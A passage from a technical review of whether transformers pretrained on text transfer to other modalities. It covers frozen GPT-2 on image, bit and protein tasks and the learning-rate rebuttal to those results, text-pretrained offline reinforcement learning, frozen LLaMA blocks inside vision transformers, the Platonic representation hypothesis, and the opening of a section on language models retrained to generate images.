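| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Pixel CIFAR-10 | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
| Remote homology | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

GPT-2 beat the ordinary random backbone on six tasks and tied on XOR, which both solved. The random network still came within about four points of GPT-2 on ListOps, pixel CIFAR-10 and proteins. Much of the random network's performance comes from the transformer design. A frozen random LSTM scored 34.4% on CIFAR-10, so switching to a random transformer added 27 points and text training added another 6.5. On MNIST, though, the random backbone contributed nothing, because a linear classifier on the raw pixels also gets about 92%.

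Bit memory gives the clearest sign that GPT-2 already had an operation it could reuse. Its first attention layer concentrated on whichever of the five strings matched the damaged one, although nobody had trained that layer on bits, which fits the general-sequence-processing explanation. GPT-2 also needed only a quarter as many training steps as the random network on bit memory and a fortieth as many on XOR, but it was no faster on CIFAR-10 or proteins.

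The backbone trained on photographs was best on both CIFAR-10 tasks and worst on proteins. Under the shared-structure explanation, text should transfer to proteins better than photographs do, as it did here. But the protein scores are low and close together, and Rothermel and colleagues point out that each score in the original paper appears to come from a single run. The text-trained backbone's three-point lead over random weights is therefore weak support for the explanation, even alongside BERT's gains on other protein tasks.

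### Copying only the mean and spread

GPT-2's standard initialisation draws weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Training then changes the standard deviation by a different amount in each layer. The random network with trained GPT-2's mean and standard deviation shows how much of the gain comes from this change alone.

It recovered all of the gain on bit memory, 5.5 of the 6.3 points on MNIST, about three quarters of the gain on ListOps and half on proteins. On the two photograph tasks it did worse than the ordinary random network, by five points on CIFAR-10 and three on its pixel version.

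Lu and colleagues conclude that simply improving the initialisation can't reproduce the benefits of language pretraining. Their results support this for photographs, where the arrangement of GPT-2's weights must matter. On the other tasks, the scale of the weights alone supplied half or more of the gain, so a better starting point explains much of the benefit. The bit memory result fits particularly poorly with the idea that pretraining transfers general sequence processing, because a network with no learned copying operation also solved the task perfectly.

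The test may also understate what the statistics of the weights can do. Luo and Shen (2026) found in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* that GPT-2's text-trained weights include many more extreme values than those of the same architecture trained on images. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread leaves out most of these extremes. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would be a stricter control, because it would keep the extreme values but destroy the weights' arrangement.

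### Depth and layer norms

Lu and colleagues also cut the networks down to their first few layers and trained only the output layer and layer norms on ListOps. With one layer, GPT-2 and the random network both scored 17%, about what networks get on this task when they learn nothing useful. With two layers, GPT-2 scored 36% and the random network 16%, and with six they scored 38% and 35%. Text-trained layers apparently need less depth than random ones to combine information from distant positions. When only the output layer was trained, GPT-2 still reached 33%, while the random network stayed at 17% even with 24 layers.

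However, a fault in the code made ListOps impossible to solve. Rothermel and colleagues found that the program cut off the expressions, which run from 500 to 2,000 tokens, at 512 tokens and dropped every closing bracket. A network could still beat 17% by finding the outermost operator, since the largest of many digits is usually 9 and the smallest is usually 0. The two-layer result is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 moves information across long distances, but not that it can evaluate nested expressions.

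The layer norms turned out to be the most important of the parts that trained. Each number in a vector has its own trained scale *γ* and shift *β*:

y = γ · x̂ + β

where *x̂* is the standardised vector. GPT-2 does this just before each attention layer, so *y* is what the frozen layer turns into queries and keys. If training pushes one number's scale close to zero, that number stops affecting which tokens match. Training the scales and shifts can thus select among the comparisons that the frozen weights are able to make. In this respect the backbone is less fixed than the word "frozen" suggests.

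With only the output layer trained, GPT-2 scored 23% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. Training the layer norms as well raised these scores to 96% and 54%. The random network also improved substantially, from 25% to 83% on MNIST and from 20% to 46% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, freezing the layer norms and training everything else as usual lowered both networks' scores by 6.7 points. GPT-2 led the random network by 6.5 points whether or not the layer norms were trained, so the benefit of pretraining on text doesn't depend on training them.

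### The baselines

The headline claim of the 2021 paper was that frozen GPT-2 performs about as well as a transformer trained entirely on the new task. The comparison combined networks of different sizes and from different sources:

| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Fully trained transformer | Source of the fully trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.4 | 38 | Published benchmark, 3 layers |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 99.1 | Lu and colleagues |
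| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 70.3 | Lu and colleagues, 3 layers |
| Pixel CIFAR-10 | 38.6 | 42 | Published benchmark, 3 layers |
| Remote homology | 12.7 | 9 | Published benchmark, 12 narrower layers |

A frozen 36-layer GPT-2 with 774 million weights scored 72.1% on CIFAR-10. The usual 12-layer version scored 68.2%, below the small transformer trained from scratch. Lu and colleagues gave that transformer three layers because deeper ones overfitted or became unstable. A fully trained LSTM beat both frozen GPT-2 and the small transformer on CIFAR-10 (73.6%) and MNIST (99.5%), and it scored 12% on proteins, almost the same as frozen GPT-2.

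When Lu and colleagues unfroze the whole 12-layer GPT-2, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 68.2% to 32.9% and pixel CIFAR-10 accuracy from 38.6% to 21.0%. The instability suggested a problem with the training. They had kept the frozen network's learning rate, which they acknowledged was not ideal, and tuned the rate only for the protein task.

### The learning-rate reply

Rothermel and colleagues used the 12-layer GPT-2 for every setup, so the networks differed only in their starting weights and in which weights were trained. They repaired ListOps and held back part of the image training data as a validation set, which the original code lacked. They tuned the learning rate for each network and then averaged test accuracy over three runs.

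| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Pixel CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2's weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Cold start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Warm start from GPT-2 | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The claim that frozen GPT-2 matches full training does not hold. It scores about 11 points below a model trained from scratch on ListOps and CIFAR-10, and 7 points below on pixel CIFAR-10. The apparent harm from unfreezing GPT-2 was also a product of the learning rate. In *A Closer Look at Cross-modal Transfer of Pretrained Transformers*, a poster on the same experiments, Rothermel, Li and colleagues note that networks whose weights are all trained generally need a much lower learning rate than frozen ones.

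Text weights still beat random weights in a frozen network on all four tasks. On pixel CIFAR-10, the lead grew from 2.5 points in the original paper to 10.5 after tuning. Rothermel and colleagues also found a benefit that the original experiments had missed. A warm start from text weights beats a cold start from random weights by 5.8 points on pixel CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and ListOps, the difference is within the variation between runs.

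Some of the warm start's lead on pixel CIFAR-10 may come from faster training. After 300,000 training steps, the warm start classified 91% of its training images correctly and the cold start 74%. The cold start was still far from fitting its data, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. The warm start was faster on all three image tasks. On pixel CIFAR-10, it matched frozen GPT-2's best score in 53,000 steps, compared with 180,000 for the cold start and 240,000 for the frozen network. On ListOps, text weights slowed training, and the warm start needed 190,000 steps compared with 100,000 for the cold start.

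Lu and colleagues had argued that frozen GPT-2 underfits, meaning that it does about equally badly on training and test data, so a bigger model should help. Rothermel and colleagues confirmed this for images. On ListOps, however, frozen GPT-2 had the largest gap of the four networks between training accuracy (52.2%) and test accuracy (46.4%), so freezing doesn't always prevent overfitting.

The reply left out the bit tasks, which fully trained transformers had already solved, and the protein task, which the released code did not support. The protein result is therefore untested against a transformer with a tuned learning rate.

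Luo and Shen compared warm and cold starts again in 2026, training all the weights, and added a larger model.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, cold start | 86.0 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2, warm start | 87.1 | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cold start | 79.7 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, warm start | 89.4 | 64.7 | 67.7 |

For GPT-2, the gain from a warm start is one to two and a half points. Llama's much larger gains on the two CIFAR tasks are partly due to a weak control, because the cold-started Llama did worse than the much smaller cold-started GPT-2. A fairer estimate compares warm-started Llama with the best cold start, which it beat by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. Luo and Shen trained warm and cold starts under identical conditions, so the objection about learning rates applies here too.

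In another experiment, every training photograph was given a random label, so the network could learn nothing general and had to memorise each picture. On CIFAR-10, GPT-2 memorised 93.9% of the labels from a warm start and 34.2% from a cold start. This is what we'd expect if pretraining on text helps by providing a better starting point for training, since text can't contain information about random labels. With real labels, the cold-started network fitted 98.7% of its training images, so text weights may help most when the training problem is hard.

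### Learning to act from recordings

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from recordings of earlier attempts. Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, treats this as sequence prediction and writes each recorded attempt as

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where *sₜ* is the state at step *t* (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), *aₜ* is the action and *Rₜ* is the total reward from that step to the end. A transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. To put it to work, the experimenter sets *R₁* to a high value, and the network produces actions like those that led to high rewards in the recordings.

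Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a network the size of Decision Transformer on Wikipedia text for six hours, then fine-tuned it on recordings of simulated robots that run, hop or walk. They scored each network on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is an expert. Over nine sets of recordings, the Wikipedia network averaged 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1, compared with 74.7 for Decision Transformer trained from random weights. Fine-tuning the Wikipedia network took 36 to 48 minutes, while training Decision Transformer took about three hours. But Reid and colleagues timed their own code against the original Decision Transformer code, so part of the speed-up may come from the software.

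In their tests, larger networks did worse when training started from random weights and better when it started from text weights. In TWIST, by contrast, the benefit of text weights shrank as the speech model grew. The difference is probably due to the amount of data. Hassid and colleagues had 150,000 hours of speech for TWIST, enough for a large network to learn from, while a large network trained on a small set of robot recordings tends to overfit.

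When Reid and colleagues froze the Wikipedia network's attention and feedforward layers, its score fell sharply, from 82.1 to 57.7 on one hopping dataset, from 77.8 to 63.3 on walking and from 43.3 to 26.4 on running. They seem to have trained only the input and output layers, and not the layer norms, which made a large difference in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether the text mattered. It replaced Wikipedia with meaningless sequences built from 100 different tokens. In one version, each token depended on the one before it through a random table of probabilities (a Markov chain). In the other, every token was an independent random draw, so the next token could not be predicted. The table gives scores after fine-tuning, averaged over 12 sets of recordings and 20 runs of each.

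| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 |

Wikipedia was the least useful of the three. A thousand steps of training on the Markov chain did as well as 80,000 steps on Wikipedia, and chains in which each token depended on the previous two or five did no better than the simplest one. A similar procedure raised the score of another algorithm, which uses a plain feedforward network without attention, from 78.0 to 84.9. That network can't copy or compare tokens, so general sequence processing can't explain its gain. The paper's tentative explanation is that pretraining makes the later optimisation smoother.

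This is the best evidence so far for the better-starting-point explanation, but it may not apply to other tasks. Kao and Lee found that random tokens hardly helped a network learn proteins, and Ri and Tsuruoka found that random words made frozen networks worse at English. The robot tasks may differ because the current state nearly determines the right action. Reid and colleagues gave their network 60 past steps instead of 20 and saw no improvement, so a network that has not learned to use context loses little.

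### Why image weights failed

Reid and colleagues also tried starting from ImageGPT, but that model averaged 3.7, barely better than random movement. They suggest that recordings of actions are more like language, which has a natural order, than like images unrolled into a line of pixels. Hassid and colleagues had a similar failure when they started a speech model from ImageGPT.

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, found a more mundane possible cause, a cap that the training program puts on the combined size of each update to the weights. ImageGPT's updates kept hitting the cap, and most of their size came from the scales and shifts of its first layer norm. Shrinking the whole update to fit the cap would have left very small changes for the rest of the network. If so, the failure is only weak evidence that pretraining on images doesn't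 transfer. Lu and colleagues' frozen Vision Transformer, which was also pretrained on images, beat random weights on five of their seven tasks.

Takagi then compared GPT-2 with a randomly initialised copy of the same size. GPT-2 did better on hopping (79.5 against 67.7), and the two were level on running and walking. In another experiment, the networks received only the current step. GPT-2 learned much faster than the random copy on all three tasks and scored 83.7 on hopping, where the random copy failed completely.

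Takagi thinks language pretraining gave GPT-2 something equivalent to context. A simpler explanation seems to be that pretraining gave the model a better starting point. With only one step of input, a network has almost no earlier information to use, so an advantage in this setting is unlikely to come from handling long sequences.

Takagi's measurements do not support the mechanism that Roger and colleagues propose for time series, in which different examples push a pretrained network's weights in similar directions. Early in training, examples pushed the weights in more conflicting directions in GPT-2 than in the random network. But Takagi used a single random seed for all the analyses and calls for a check with many more.

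### A much larger frozen model

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, repeated the frozen experiment with Gemma 4 31B, which has about 250 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2. Bektursun froze six of its 60 layers and trained only small input and output layers around them, with 113,000 weights in total. The tasks included copying bit strings, adding binary numbers and predicting a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. The baseline was a frozen random transformer of the same width. A randomly initialized copy of Gemma would have been an unfair comparison, because Gemma omits the usual division by √*d* in its attention scores and so behaves badly with random weights.

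The table gives the percentage of bits wrong on the longest strings, except for the cell rule, where the published length is ambiguous. Random guessing gets 50% wrong.

| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random transformer, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.1 | 28.3 and 30.8 |
| Addition | 20.9 | 38.0 and 37.9 |
| Cell rule | 25.2 | 47.4 and 49.3 |

Weights pretrained on text still beat random weights in a frozen network at this scale. The comparison with training from scratch is mixed, as it was for GPT-2. When recalling an item from a list, frozen Gemma got 5% of bits wrong and a small transformer trained from scratch got 44% wrong, though Bektursun tried only two learning rates for the small transformer. The small transformer matched or beat frozen Gemma on copying and parts of the cell task.

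A harder test used a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. With a single frozen Gemma layer, the agent succeeded 60% of the time on average, but two runs learned the task well and one failed entirely. With random weights in the same layer, it succeeded about 1% of the time. An established method without a language model succeeded 74% of the time.

Bektursun also says that Gemma was trained only on text. This may be wrong, since Google DeepMind trained at least one other Gemma 4 model on images and audio as well. If the 31-billion-weight model was also trained on images, its success with the robot arm is weaker evidence about transfer from language.

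To find out what the robot agent used, Bektursun removed single attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own set of matches. Removing a head in the frozen layer that attends strongly to earlier occurrences of the same word in English cut the agent's success rate from 63% to 10%, while removing one that rarely does this cut it to 47%. The effect was smaller on average across five trained agents, but still present. This result seems to favour general sequence processing, since a head that matches words in English also mattered for moving cubes. Across all 32 heads in the layer, however, those that matched words more strongly tended to matter less for the robot's success.

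## Language-model layers in image recognition

Frozen GPT-2 processed photographs almost entirely with layers trained on text, and it performed worse than a network trained from scratch once both had a suitable learning rate. Another method relies less on text-trained layers. It trains an ordinary image network with a single text-trained block added near its end. Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, reported that this improved results on photographs, video, 3D scans and traffic forecasting.

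### One frozen block

Their image network is a Vision Transformer, which cuts a photograph into 196 patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the classifier reads only that token. Pang and colleagues took the last block of LLaMA-7B and placed it between the image network and the classifier, with a trainable linear layer on each side to match the lengths of the vectors:

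image network → linear layer → frozen LLaMA block → linear layer → classifier

The LLaMA block's weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. Every patch can attend to every other patch, whereas in LLaMA a word can attend only to earlier words. LLaMA's encoding of word positions is also removed. The network never receives text. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the image network starts from random weights.

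The block raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% in the smallest of three image networks, from 80.1% to 80.7% in the middle one and from 80.6% to 81.7% in the largest. It also raised the largest network's accuracy on photographs that tend to fool classifiers from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the middle network's accuracy at recognising actions in video from 64.7% to 65.9%. But on one collection of 3D shapes, the block slightly lowered accuracy at two of the three point densities tested.

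Pang and colleagues ran two controls for the extra size of the network. One replaced the LLaMA block with a simple nonlinear step, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. The other replaced it with a randomly initialised LLaMA block and trained it with the rest of the network.

| Task | Plain network | Frozen LLaMA block | Same trainable weights, no block | Random block, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
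| ImageNet, middle network (% correct) | 80.1 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| Cropped 3D scans of objects (% correct) | 83.1 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Forecasting paths in traffic (final error, lower is better) | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Finding the photograph for a caption (% right first time) | 49.7 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| Questions about 3D rooms (% correct) | 47.2 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 47.3 |

On ImageNet, the extra trainable weights account for half of the gain, which leaves 0.3 points for the LLaMA block. The extra weights don't help on the tasks involving traffic, captions or questions about rooms, so the block's lead there is harder to attribute to size. But the caption task is weak evidence about purely visual networks, because its image network started from CLIP, a model trained on photographs with captions.

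The random block is a weak control. It adds about 200 million trainable weights to an image network of 22 million, so it probably overfits. A frozen text-trained block should be compared with a frozen random block, which Pang and colleagues did not include. When they unfroze the LLaMA block on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 78.9%. With both blocks trainable, starting from text weights therefore gave accuracy two points higher than starting from random weights, but a network with no added block was more accurate than either.

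The size of the language model and the position of its block in the image network also affected accuracy. In shorter training runs, where the plain network scored 75.3%, blocks from OPT models with 1.3 billion weights or more raised accuracy, with the 6.7-billion-weight model's block raising it to 76.3%. Blocks from the two smallest OPT models lowered it to about 71.6%, but training with them was unstable, and Pang and colleagues had to reduce the learning rate, which may have caused some of the drop. A LLaMA block lowered accuracy to 72.7% at the front of the image network and raised it to 75.8% at the end.

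### Information filtering

Pang and colleagues explain the gains with the information filtering hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the frozen block picks out informative tokens, such as the patches that cover a dog rather than the lawn behind it, and amplifies their effect on the prediction.

The idea came from pictures of the network's activation, which measures how far each patch's vector lies from the average vector for that photograph. With the LLaMA block in place, the patches with high activation traced the object more closely. Pang and colleagues tested this on photographs from 50 classes in which the object's outline is known. They selected the patches whose activation was above a threshold, then divided the number of patches that were both selected and on the object by the number that were either. The networks with a LLaMA block generally scored higher than those without. Attention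 scores matched the object less well than activation did, and most attention heads remained noisy.

The difficulty is that the classifier never reads the patch vectors that come out of the last layer. It reads the class token, which collects information from the patches through those same noisy attention scores. Pang and colleagues bridge the gap by supposing that the class token's final vector is roughly proportional to a weighted sum of the final patch vectors:

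z[class] ∝ Σᵥ wᵥ · z[v]

Here *wᵥ* is the attention score for patch *v* and *z[v]* is that patch's vector after the added layers. The two sides are equal only if the added layers are linear, and a transformer block is not linear.

Another measurement by Pang and colleagues also fits poorly with the idea that the LLaMA block acts as a filter. Activation already matched the object better at the linear layer before the block, so training alongside the block had evidently changed the earlier layers. They concede that their hypothesis can't separate the functions of different layers and doesn't explain how training makes the patch vectors work with the frozen block. They also call their activation measures lossy, since a network can encode information in other ways.

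### Gradients during training

Bai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen Language Models are Gradient Coherence Rectifiers in Vision Transformers*, looked for the answer in the training itself. Each photograph in a batch produces a gradient, the direction and amount by which it would change each weight. For every weight, Bai and colleagues computed a signal-to-noise ratio from the gradients *g* of the photographs in the batch:

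GSNR = (mean of g)² / (variance of g)

If four photographs push a weight by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is 200. If they push it by 1, −1, 1 and −1, the pushes cancel and the ratio is zero. A high ratio means that an update reflects patterns common to many photographs rather than the peculiarities of a few, which should help the network on new photographs.

Placing the last LLaMA block at the end of the middle-sized Vision Transformer raised the ratio in all 12 blocks of the image network, and most in the blocks nearest to LLaMA. The network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With the LLaMA block at the front, the ratio hardly rose. Training signals travel backwards from the classifier, so a block at the front can't affect the signals that reach the layers after it. This explains why the block's position matters, which information filtering does not explain.

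If the LLaMA block helps by improving the training signal, the network should not need it after training. Bai and colleagues tested this by training the network with two routes to the answer, one through the LLaMA block and one around it. They minimised a mixture of the two losses, gave the direct route more weight as training went on, and then removed the LLaMA block. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining image network and the change in GSNR, calculated from their figures.

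| Data | Image network | Trained normally | Trained with LLaMA, then without it | Change in GSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Middle | 80.1 | 80.3 | +12% |
| ImageNet | Largest | 80.6 | 80.9 | +15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smallest | 70.2 | 71.3 | +20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Middle | 71.6 | 73.4 | +6% |
| Caltech-256 | Smallest | 39.7 | 40.3 | +43% |
| Caltech-256 | Middle | 47.2 | 48.2 | +64% |
| Video actions | Middle | 64.7 | 64.6 | +1% |
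| Video actions | Largest | 65.0 | 65.9 | +9% |

Accuracy improved in seven of the eight cases even though the LLaMA block was absent at test time, so the block can't have been filtering tokens then. The ImageNet gains are about a third of those Pang and colleagues got by keeping the block, so some of the benefit may depend on keeping it.

The evidence that gradient agreement causes the gain is weaker. Agreement and the gain rose together, but not in proportion. The biggest rise in agreement, 64%, came with a gain of one point, while a 6% rise came with a gain of nearly two. Bai and colleagues compare the LLaMA network with the plain one but not with one that has a frozen random block, so their results can't show that text training makes the gradients agree. Earlier results are also mixed. Roger and colleagues' pretrained networks showed such agreement, but Takagi's GPT-2 did not.

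### A stronger image network

The networks that Pang and colleagues improved on ImageNet had learned only from labelled photographs. The largest network was barely better than one a quarter of its size, so there was plenty of room for any addition to improve it. In *Language-Unlocked ViT (LUViT)*, Kuzucu, Naeem and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with better initial training. They first trained the image network as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct photographs with 75% of their patches hidden, and then fine-tuned it on labels.

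| Addition to the image network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2 |
| Frozen LLaMA block | 83.1 |
| Small layers with as many trainable weights as the frozen set-up | 83.1 |
| LLaMA block with LoRA | 83.6 |
| Random block with LoRA | 83.2 |
| Small layers with as many trainable weights as the LoRA set-up | 83.3 |

The frozen block's benefit disappeared, as one would expect if the block had mainly been making up for weak training of the image network. A gain returned only when Kuzucu and colleagues added LoRA matrices to the LLaMA block and trained them during the reconstruction stage as well, so that the image network and the block could adapt to each other.

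They also tested a randomly initialised block with the same LoRA matrices, a control close to the one missing in 2023. It did no better than the plain network, so LLaMA's weights do seem to improve accuracy. The gain is 0.4 points, or 200 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs.

The gain was larger on photographs that mislead classifiers (36.0% against 33.8%). In a test that pastes the object onto the background of a different class, the LLaMA network scored 85.3% and the plain one 83.2%. Kuzucu and colleagues connect this with attention. Their network spreads attention more widely for background patches than for the object in 83% of photographs, compared with 43% for the plain network. They interpret the improvement as a sign that semantic knowledge reaches the image network. However, they reported the random block only on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs, so a random block might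 also improve resistance to odd backgrounds.

### Starting an image classifier from BERT

*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues) copied a whole text model, BERT, instead of one block. It replaced BERT's word vectors with a linear layer that turns each patch of an ImageNet photograph into a vector, and added a class token, new positional embeddings and a two-layer classifier. One version trained only these new parts and kept BERT's layers frozen. The other did the same for the first 2,000 steps, while the new parts adjusted to BERT's layers, and then trained everything.

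In both versions, the classifier that started from BERT beat the one that started from random weights. *Better Together* shows the accuracies only in a chart, so the size of the gain is best judged from a similar experiment. In Luo and Shen's experiment, starting from GPT-2 raised ImageNet accuracy by about two points, but neither of their networks reached 70%. The middle-sized Vision Transformer that Pang and colleagues trained from scratch reached 80.1%. It is easier for a network that starts from text-trained weights to beat one that starts from random weights when neither is well trained. *Better Together* describes a careful search over training settings for its other experiments, but not for this one.

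Gupta and colleagues conclude that the semantic knowledge of language models provides a strong starting point for vision. Their reasoning begins with a linear model of how images *X* and text *Y* arise from the same world:

X = A_c θ_c + A_x θ_x + noise

Y = B_c θ_c + B_y θ_y + noise

The factors *θ_c*, such as what kind of animal is present, affect both images and text, while *θ_x* affects only images and *θ_y* only text. Gupta and colleagues prove that text samples reduce the uncertainty about *θ_c* even if no text describes any of the images, because the information from images and text adds up. An extra sentence sometimes reduces this uncertainty more than an extra image does, because it covers something that the images miss.

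The proof assumes that the matrices *A* and *B*, which connect the factors to the data, are known. A network started from BERT has to learn the connection from patches to BERT's internal features, and the proof does not guarantee that it will learn the one that lets it use what BERT learned about dogs. Gaber and colleagues' models failed to learn such a connection even between two copies of English.

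The paper's evidence for semantics comes from a different experiment, which trained an image classifier on photographs and written descriptions of the same classes. Average accuracy over nine datasets rose from 81.5% to 84.0%, with the largest gains in distinguishing models of cars and aircraft. Semantically unrelated data gave no improvement. However, the descriptions were labeled by class and the classifier started from the average text vector of each class, whereas BERT's weights have no such link to ImageNet's classes.

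Copying pretrained weights into a new network can help even when they contain no knowledge of the subject, as Luo and Shen's test with random labels showed. *Procedural Core* (2026) initializes networks from a compact set of weights intended to give them generic structure. The method was designed for Vision Transformers, but the paper also tested it on language models with 124 million weights. After training on 2 billion tokens, these language models had about 4% lower perplexity than randomly initialized ones on both English and code.

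*Let ViT Speak* (2026) trained a single transformer on a billion captioned images and then tested its frozen visual features. Starting from the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 text model did not produce stronger features than starting from random weights, although semantic knowledge ought to matter most when a network learns to describe pictures in words. The paper attributes this to the text model's ability to predict much of a caption from the preceding words, which reduces its need to learn from the image. The network started from random weights did rely more on the image, as its attention patterns showed, so the text model's knowledge may be a handicap for learning visual features.

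### The platonic representation hypothesis

Both *Better Together* and Bai and colleagues appeal to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), by You and colleagues, states it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data or modality. The name refers to Plato's ideal Forms, of which the things we perceive are imperfect copies. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are imperfect copies of the same original, which a good enough model of either would recover.

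The usual measurement takes photographs with captions, and gives the photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each pair *i*, it finds the *k* photographs whose vectors lie closest to that photograph's and the *k* captions whose vectors lie closest to that caption's. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mNN = |S(φᵢ) ∩ S(ψᵢ)| / k

where *S* is the set of neighbours, *φᵢ* the caption's vector and *ψᵢ* the photograph's. With 1,000 pairs and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The models never need to share a vocabulary, because the measure compares only which items each one treats as alike. Bai and colleagues found that the score rose with the size of both models, from 0.086 for their smallest pair to 0.133 for their largest.

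Ruthard found in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* that language models that predict text better also generalise better when connected to an image model. The method joined a frozen image model to a frozen language model using 563,000 captioned images and less than an hour on one graphics processor, and reached 51% accuracy on ImageNet.

The main objection is that raw similarity scores rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, identifies two. Unrelated networks score higher by chance when their vectors have more dimensions, as those of large models do. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. The paper corrects for both by repeatedly shuffling which inputs are paired,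 recomputing the scores, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

After the correction, the upward trend largely vanished for measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors, such as CKA, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. Models' representations are increasingly similar in which items are close to one another, but not in how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a refinement because similarity in the whole arrangement would imply similarity in neighbours, but not the reverse.

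You et al. think this verdict confuses scale with what a measure compares. They linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network of connections with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole collection, and it still rose with model size. The rise was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match closely. On this account, large models converge globally in structure but not in distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares these criteria and examines under which training conditions independent runs reliably agree.

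### Whether convergence explains a gain from copied weights

Even if the hypothesis is right, it is about the vectors that trained models produce, not their weights. Two networks can arrange dogs, cats and lorries in the same pattern using different computations, as Nikankin and colleagues found for image and text versions of the same task. They can also use different coordinates for the same pattern. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change nearest-neighbour scores, but a weight matrix gives useless results on rotated input. Copied weights can therefore help only if something translates between the two coordinate systems.

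In the set-up of Pang and colleagues, the linear layer before the LLaMA block can do this. The image network also has many layers in which to form abstract features before the block receives them. Bai and colleagues found that late layers of LLaMA and of an image network resemble each other more than early ones do, and the gains on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. With the block always at the end of the image network, accuracy was 70.7% with LLaMA's first block and 74.3% with its 24th, compared with 71.6% for the plain network. Similarity is therefore a plausible guide to which block to insert, but LLaMA's early and late blocks also differ in other ways, such as the scale of their weights, that could also explain the results.

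Convergence explains the results of the classifier that starts from BERT less well. BERT's first layer receives image patches that have passed through only one linear map, and image and text models are least alike at that depth. Inserting a LLaMA block that early hurt performance in both sets of experiments.

The convergence hypothesis also implies that a good enough image model will reach the shared representation from images alone. Text weights could get it there sooner, but their advantage should shrink as the image model's own training improves. Consistent with this, the frozen LLaMA block stopped helping once Kuzucu and colleagues had pretrained the image network, and starting from text weights gave no better features after training on a billion captioned images. But the advantage would also shrink if text weights were only easier to train, so these results do not favour convergence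 over a better starting point. Testing a frozen block with shuffled text weights in place of the LLaMA block would help distinguish these explanations.

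## Language models retrained to generate images

Developers can turn pictures into tokens, which a language model learns to predict one after another from a written description, much as it predicts words. Two controlled tests, from 2023 and 2026, found that starting from a text-trained model did not improve the pictures, even though the descriptions are ordinary text.

### From picture to tokens

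The tokens come from an image tokenizer, a separate network that developers train first. In the classic design, the VQ-VAE, an encoder shrinks the picture to a grid of vectors. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a trained list of several thousand vectors, and the entry's number becomes the token. A decoder learns to rebuild the picture from the chosen entries. This resembles the clustering that produces speech units, except that the encoder, codebook and decoder train together to make the rebuilt picture look like the original.

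In *Liquid*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) adapted Google's Gemma, a language model, to take in these tokens. Gemma has a vocabulary of 256,000 text tokens and represents "a small dog" as the numbers 235250, 2301 and 5929. The researchers added 8,192 rows to both its embedding table and its output layer, one for each image token, and left the rest of the network alone. Each training sequence is a caption followed by the picture's 1,024 tokens, row by row from the top left. The model trains on next-token prediction as before. To draw a picture, it reads a caption and samples 1,024 image tokens, which the decoder turns into pixels.

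Most systems also drop the caption from about a tenth of the training examples. The model can then score each image token twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerate the difference:

score = s_without + γ (s_with − s_without)

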